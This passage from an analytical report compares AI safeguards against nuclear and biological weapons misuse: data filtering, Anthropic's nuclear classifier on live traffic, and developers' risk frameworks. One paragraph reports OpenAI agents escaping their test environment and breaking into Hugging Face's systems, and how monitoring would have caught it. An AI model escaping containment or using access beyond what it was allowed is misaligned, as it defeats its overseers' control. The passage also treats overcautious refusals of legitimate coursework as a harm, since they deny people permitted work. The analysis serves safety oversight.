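For these models, biology has a written boundary that is easy to apply and requires no security clearance. A list of organisms works quite well for sequences, though it is a poor guide to dangerous text. This counts against the claim's fourth premise, that biology has no equivalent of the nuclear boundary. Such a boundary is broad, however. Evo 2's exclusion covered viruses that attack crops as well as those that attack people, and scientists working on vaccines or plant disease might have wanted a model that handled them well.

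The nearest nuclear counterpart may be models that learn physics from equations and simulations. Carlson says the weapons laboratories are adapting their training method for large models of this type. Any weapons data these models learn from would already be under secrecy rules at the laboratories, whereas much of the world's viral sequence data is in public databases.

The Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict some new data before AI developers can get it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that most AI safety work deals with later stages, such as training a model or checking its answers. Their proposal would give biology something like the protection that secrecy gives nuclear weapons. They also argue that keeping such data scarce would make it safer to release models openly, because people would have less data to retrain them with.

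### The missing nuclear experiment

No published experiment appears to have removed only nuclear content from a language model's training data and measured the effect. The closest is *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a way to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of a model so that developers can remove that part after training. The researchers tested it with a model trained on Wikipedia, first with biology as the unwanted subject and then with "Military and Warfare".

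The results were similar for both subjects. The method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than ordinary filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, although it made training less efficient. This is slight evidence that biology is not unusually hard to separate from neighbouring subjects. But a Wikipedia category on warfare is mostly about battles, armies and equipment, so the experiment provides very little evidence about weapon physics.

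Other published nuclear work adds data instead of removing it. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a small model trained on text about civilian nuclear power. The model learned some of the specialised vocabulary but did not write very coherently. The experiment didn't test whether knowledge of reactors helps a model answer questions about weapons, which someone developing a nuclear filter would need to know.

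Researchers would not need to see any secrets to measure how much useful knowledge a model loses through nuclear filtering. They could remove public text about weapon design, train a model on the rest, and test whether it can still answer questions from a reactor engineering course. Measuring how well filtering limits the model's knowledge of weapon design is harder, because people with access to the secrets would have to vet the test questions.

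The weapons laboratories could run the most informative test. They could ask one of their models the same questions before and after training it on secret documents, and have cleared experts mark the answers. The difference would show how much useful knowledge secrecy keeps out of commercial models. The laboratories would probably have to keep the results secret.

### What a model can work out or look up

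Leaving a document out of training doesn't guarantee that a model lacks its contents. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes training models after removing passages and others that shared a run of words with them. The models could still complete some of the removed passages word for word, presumably because similar wording remained elsewhere in the data. Nuclear secrecy has the same weakness, since parts of a secret report's content can circulate in public while the report stays locked away.

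A model may also make up for missing data by learning related things. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model whose training data had been filtered to remove Rust, a programming language. Of the Rust code it wrote, 17.6% compiled, meaning that it passed the automatic check a program needs before it can run. The figure for an unfiltered model was 44.7%. The filtered model's remaining ability may have come from similar languages or from bits of Rust that the filter missed. After a further 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

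Weapon knowledge may be harder to infer than a programming language. Nuclear weapons knowledge may be easier to infer than biological knowledge, because a model can calculate some of what was left out, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues expect many important facts about viruses to need measurement. If this difference holds, leaving data out of training would protect biology for longer than it protects nuclear secrets, the opposite of what the claim would suggest.

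Search tools create a more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and, with each one, gave the models the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, although they had never learned the material. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, made them much less able to use the summaries. However, no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. A company can use a conversation filter to check what its own model retrieves, but it can't do that for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

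A training-data filter does not affect what a model reads after training. With a search tool, a model can find the reconstructed 1918 virus sequence, the horsepox paper and Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. It can also collect and combine scattered public facts about nuclear weapons. Secrecy still protects nuclear information that has never leaked, because a search tool can find only what someone has published.

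## Reports from filters in use

Unlike test questions, real conversations aren't labelled in advance, so a developer doesn't already know which ones are harmful. Few people outside the company can see how its filter handles them. Anthropic has published a short account of how its nuclear filter performed on part of Claude's traffic. For most other developers, the best public evidence is in their risk policies, which show how much attention they give nuclear weapons compared with biology.

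### The nuclear filter on real traffic

When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, the company was already running it on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic found real conversations more complex and surprising than the invented ones in its test, but concluded that the filter still worked well.

In live use, the filter made mistakes that it had not made in the test. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events.

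Anthropic took the lack of false positives in its test as a sign that the filter would leave legitimate discussions alone, but the live results show why a test with about 80 harmless questions could not establish that. They also show that a filter can make mistakes even when the written rule behind it is clear. The NNSA designed its risk indicators to separate weapons development from talk about policy, and nobody disputes that a question about the news is harmless, yet the filter still misclassified some of these conversations. More examples of people discussing a war would probably have improved the filter more than a sharper definition.

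News is a problem for filters because it changes what people ask about. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in a hundred conversations about nuclear crises. It would raise 10 false alarms in a month with 1,000 such conversations, and 5,000 in a month with 500,000. A biology filter would face a similar surge during an outbreak, when many more people ask how a virus spreads, so the nuclear field has no obvious advantage here.

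Reviewing conversations together could also hide a real weapons question if it were grouped with conversations about that week's news and mistaken for one of them. But if a group came from a single user, reviewing it together could expose someone who was collecting harmless information that becomes dangerous when combined. Anthropic does not explain how it groups the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is more likely.

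Anthropic's evidence that its nuclear filter catches harmful conversations comes from its own staff. The filter flagged questions from some testers who were routinely trying to get worrying answers out of Claude and did not know the filter was running. They could not have tailored their questions to it, which makes this a fairer trial than one they had prepared for. But their questions were deliberately worrying, and a person with something to hide would probably write less obvious ones. Anthropic gives no example of the filter catching a real user who was trying to build a weapon.

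### How much a company's own account can prove

Anthropic's account is good evidence that the filter ran on real traffic, that it sometimes mistook news for dangerous content, that a second step corrected some of these errors, and that the filter caught some test questions. Anthropic had little reason to invent the false alarms, since they are mildly embarrassing. But the account gives no counts, so readers can't work out how often any of this happened.

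Outsiders would need to know how many conversations the filter screened, how many it flagged, how many of those were harmful, and what Anthropic did about the harmful ones. The second and third figures would give the filter's precision, the share of flagged conversations that were harmful. If the filter flagged 1,000 conversations and 20 were harmful, its precision was 2%, which might be acceptable for a monitor but not for a filter that blocks answers. Anthropic's statement that the filter "still performed well" is consistent with a precision of either 2% or 80%.

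The detection rate is much harder to measure in live use because it depends on how many harmful conversations the filter missed. Suppose again that ten conversations in a million are harmful and the filter catches 95% of them. It then misses one harmful conversation in every two million, so staff would have to read about two million unflagged conversations to expect to find one, which they are unlikely to do.

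Planting harmful questions in the traffic is more practical, and Anthropic's unsuspecting testers did this by accident. If they had planted 100 questions and the filter had caught 95, the true detection rate for questions of that kind would probably be between 89% and 98%. Anthropic reports the catches but not how many questions the testers asked or how many got through. Publishing both numbers would reveal very little to an attacker.

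OpenAI has published a more specific test of a different safeguard, the system that monitors its AI agents during training and evaluation. In July 2026, some of those agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. These times are more informative than a general statement that monitoring works, but they are weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning how this one had happened.

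It is difficult to test a nuclear filter by replaying a real case, because there is no known case of someone using a chatbot to build a nuclear weapon. Outside checking is also difficult, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The NNSA presumably did not review the real conversations for that reason, and Anthropic does not mention anyone else who did.

### Whether other developers use the nuclear filter

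Anthropic presented its work with the NNSA as a blueprint for any AI developer. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the filter or the risk indicators. This is weak evidence that none does, since a company might prefer not to say which questions it filters.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Five months after the announcement, the Forum published *Research Update* (2026), which grew out of its nuclear security workshops. The update mentions Anthropic's filter only as a linked example of something a developer could do. Other options include removing information from models and limiting what nuclear operators make public. The Forum reports no other company using the filter and sees substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and which industry should carry them out.

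Part of the reason may be that the NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, while the Frontier Model Forum's workshops dealt with civilian sites and materials. The Forum proposes that the AI and nuclear industries develop shared descriptions of how an attack might happen and tests that need no secret information. It wants them to build on methods that have already worked between AI developers and biosecurity specialists. On this account, the nuclear field can learn from biology about working with AI companies, even though its own rules are much older.

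OpenAI seemed to be in a good position to get the NNSA's help. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, the company agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on AI safety. OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* that it builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making nuclear and radiological weapons, and tests how reliably its models refuse them. It does not say there whether officials helped write the criteria.

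Anthropic's dispute with the government deepened in February 2026. NDTV Profit's *Pentagon Taps OpenAI After Kicking Off Anthropic From US Defence Systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after President Trump's order to stop using its products. A day later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic's relations with at least one part of the government later improved. Business Today reported in October that the company had expanded its federal work through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. That agreement does not necessarily restore cooperation on nuclear testing, which depends on the Energy Department.

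It matters whether other companies follow, because users can switch to their models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe AI risks, says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If someone asks another company's model about weapon design, even a good filter at Anthropic reveals nothing about that person's intentions.

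### Letting some users through

Biology filters depend more on exceptions. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions. OpenAI's types of safeguard include "trust-based access", in which a developer argues that a model is safe to provide because its users will not misuse it. Google lists identity checks among the measures it may apply to a model with dangerous abilities.

These arrangements give the developer information that is not in the text of a question. A list of approved laboratories helps identify who is asking, which is some of the same kind of information that Souza and colleagues' program for sorting diplomatic cables got from the names of senders and recipients. A question about how a mutation affects a virus's spread may deserve an answer if it comes from a vaccine institute, but closer review if it comes from an anonymous account.

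Exemptions can make a filter look more accurate without improving it. Suppose a biology filter wrongly stops 1,000 conversations a month, 600 of them from vaccine laboratories. If the developer exempts those laboratories, false alarms fall to 400, although the filter makes the same judgements as before. The developer also accepts a new risk, since an exempt scientist could misuse the model or someone could steal that scientist's account. A reader comparing two biology filters would need to know how many users were exempt from each and how often reviewers rejected applications for exemption.

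The published figures do not measure how often a filter interrupts virologists' work. Cunningham and colleagues counted flags across all of Claude's traffic, and the specialists who reported needless refusals by ChatGPT agent were looking for weaknesses rather than doing their ordinary work.

People whose jobs involve nuclear weapon design work mostly at government laboratories, which can run AI models on their own computers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories share. Acting NNSA administrator Teresa Robbins said the partnership would help the laboratories with national security problems. A company can therefore be strict about weapon design on its public service without cutting off these scientists. Vaccine researchers, by contrast, work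 at universities and companies around the world, and many presumably use the same public services as everyone else.

This gives nuclear filtering a practical advantage, although secrecy is only part of the cause. The government employs the designers and owns the laboratories, so it can provide separate computers whether or not a list of secrets would make a good filter. Separate computers don't help reactor engineers, historians and students. Anthropic warns that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework.

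Counting complaints would be a poor way to compare the two fields. A biologist who is refused knows it and can object, but a student may never find out that Anthropic's nuclear filter flagged their question. Nuclear engineers might complain less than biologists because their filter is more accurate, because fewer of them ask borderline questions, or because they cannot see the filter's mistakes.

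### Nuclear weapons in developers' risk policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts biological and chemical weapons among the risks it tracks most closely. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second group, for risks it is still researching. OpenAI tests for the tracked abilities when it releases a major model, and must have strong safeguards ready if the model reaches a set threshold. A model reaches the first threshold for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. Nuclear weapons have no such threshold. If a model showed a dangerous nuclear ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

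OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The company does not say which criteria nuclear weapons fail, so the last column of the table is an inference from the reasons it gives for the move.

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | How nuclear weapons seem to fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A way for advanced AI to lead to severe harm | Uncertain, because of the physical barriers |
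| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Probably fail, because full study requires secret information |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Meet it |
| Net new | Harm that people could not cause in the same way with the tools of 2021 | Uncertain, because nobody outside government can say how much a model adds |
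| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Meet it |

OpenAI attributes the move to the scarcity of nuclear material and equipment and to the secrecy that prevents full testing. Ease of filtering is not among the criteria, so the move is not evidence that OpenAI finds nuclear questions easier to filter.

The secrecy may matter more to the ranking than it first appears. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations. A subject that outsiders cannot test will have difficulty meeting that standard, however dangerous it is. If it isn't tracked, it misses the regular testing that might reveal a change in the danger. OpenAI had met this problem in 2024, when it evaluated its o1 model using only unclassified information. It concluded that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully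 help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would require work with the Energy Department. Biology is tracked partly because developers can test it without a government's permission to use the relevant information.

OpenAI had some ability to test, however. Its agreement with the national laboratories came before the April 2025 change, so it already had staff with clearances and a connection to people who could judge nuclear answers. Reviewing how laboratory scientists use a model is not the same as testing whether it could help a terrorist, but with these staff and contacts, lack of access is a less complete explanation.

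The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding important risks, but was "fine with" narrowing the weapons category to biology and chemistry.

OpenAI kept the same position a year later. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, but says that OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against the first two. It repeats the earlier reasons about secrecy and physical barriers almost word for word. The top two of its three risk levels for these weapons describe only biological and chemical threats.

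The document also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A radiological device might reach that threshold without coming near the thousands of casualties in the 2025 policy. OpenAI still wrote no separate level for such devices, so its reason was more likely doubt about how likely AI is to contribute, or about how to measure its contribution, than a belief that the possible harm is too small.

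The *Preparedness Framework* may change. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach in May, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by August. Cybersecurity prompted the rewrite, after a new model called Astra came close to OpenAI's highest danger level in that field. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

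In April 2026, Google instead set a single critical threshold for all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The same version of the policy added a lower threshold for attacks that would be significant but not severe. A model could cross either threshold on its biology skills alone. Google formally keeps nuclear weapons in the policy but does not say there how much nuclear testing it does or whether it considers the subject easier to filter.

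Anthropic's choices are the most informative because the NNSA had given it the nuclear help that OpenAI said it needed. Yet its 2026 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, not nuclear ones. If developers gave nuclear weapons lower priority only because testing is difficult, Anthropic should have been the company most likely to keep a nuclear threshold. Its choice suggests that developers also judge the nuclear risk to be lower, although its dispute with the government may have made continued nuclear testing seem less dependable.
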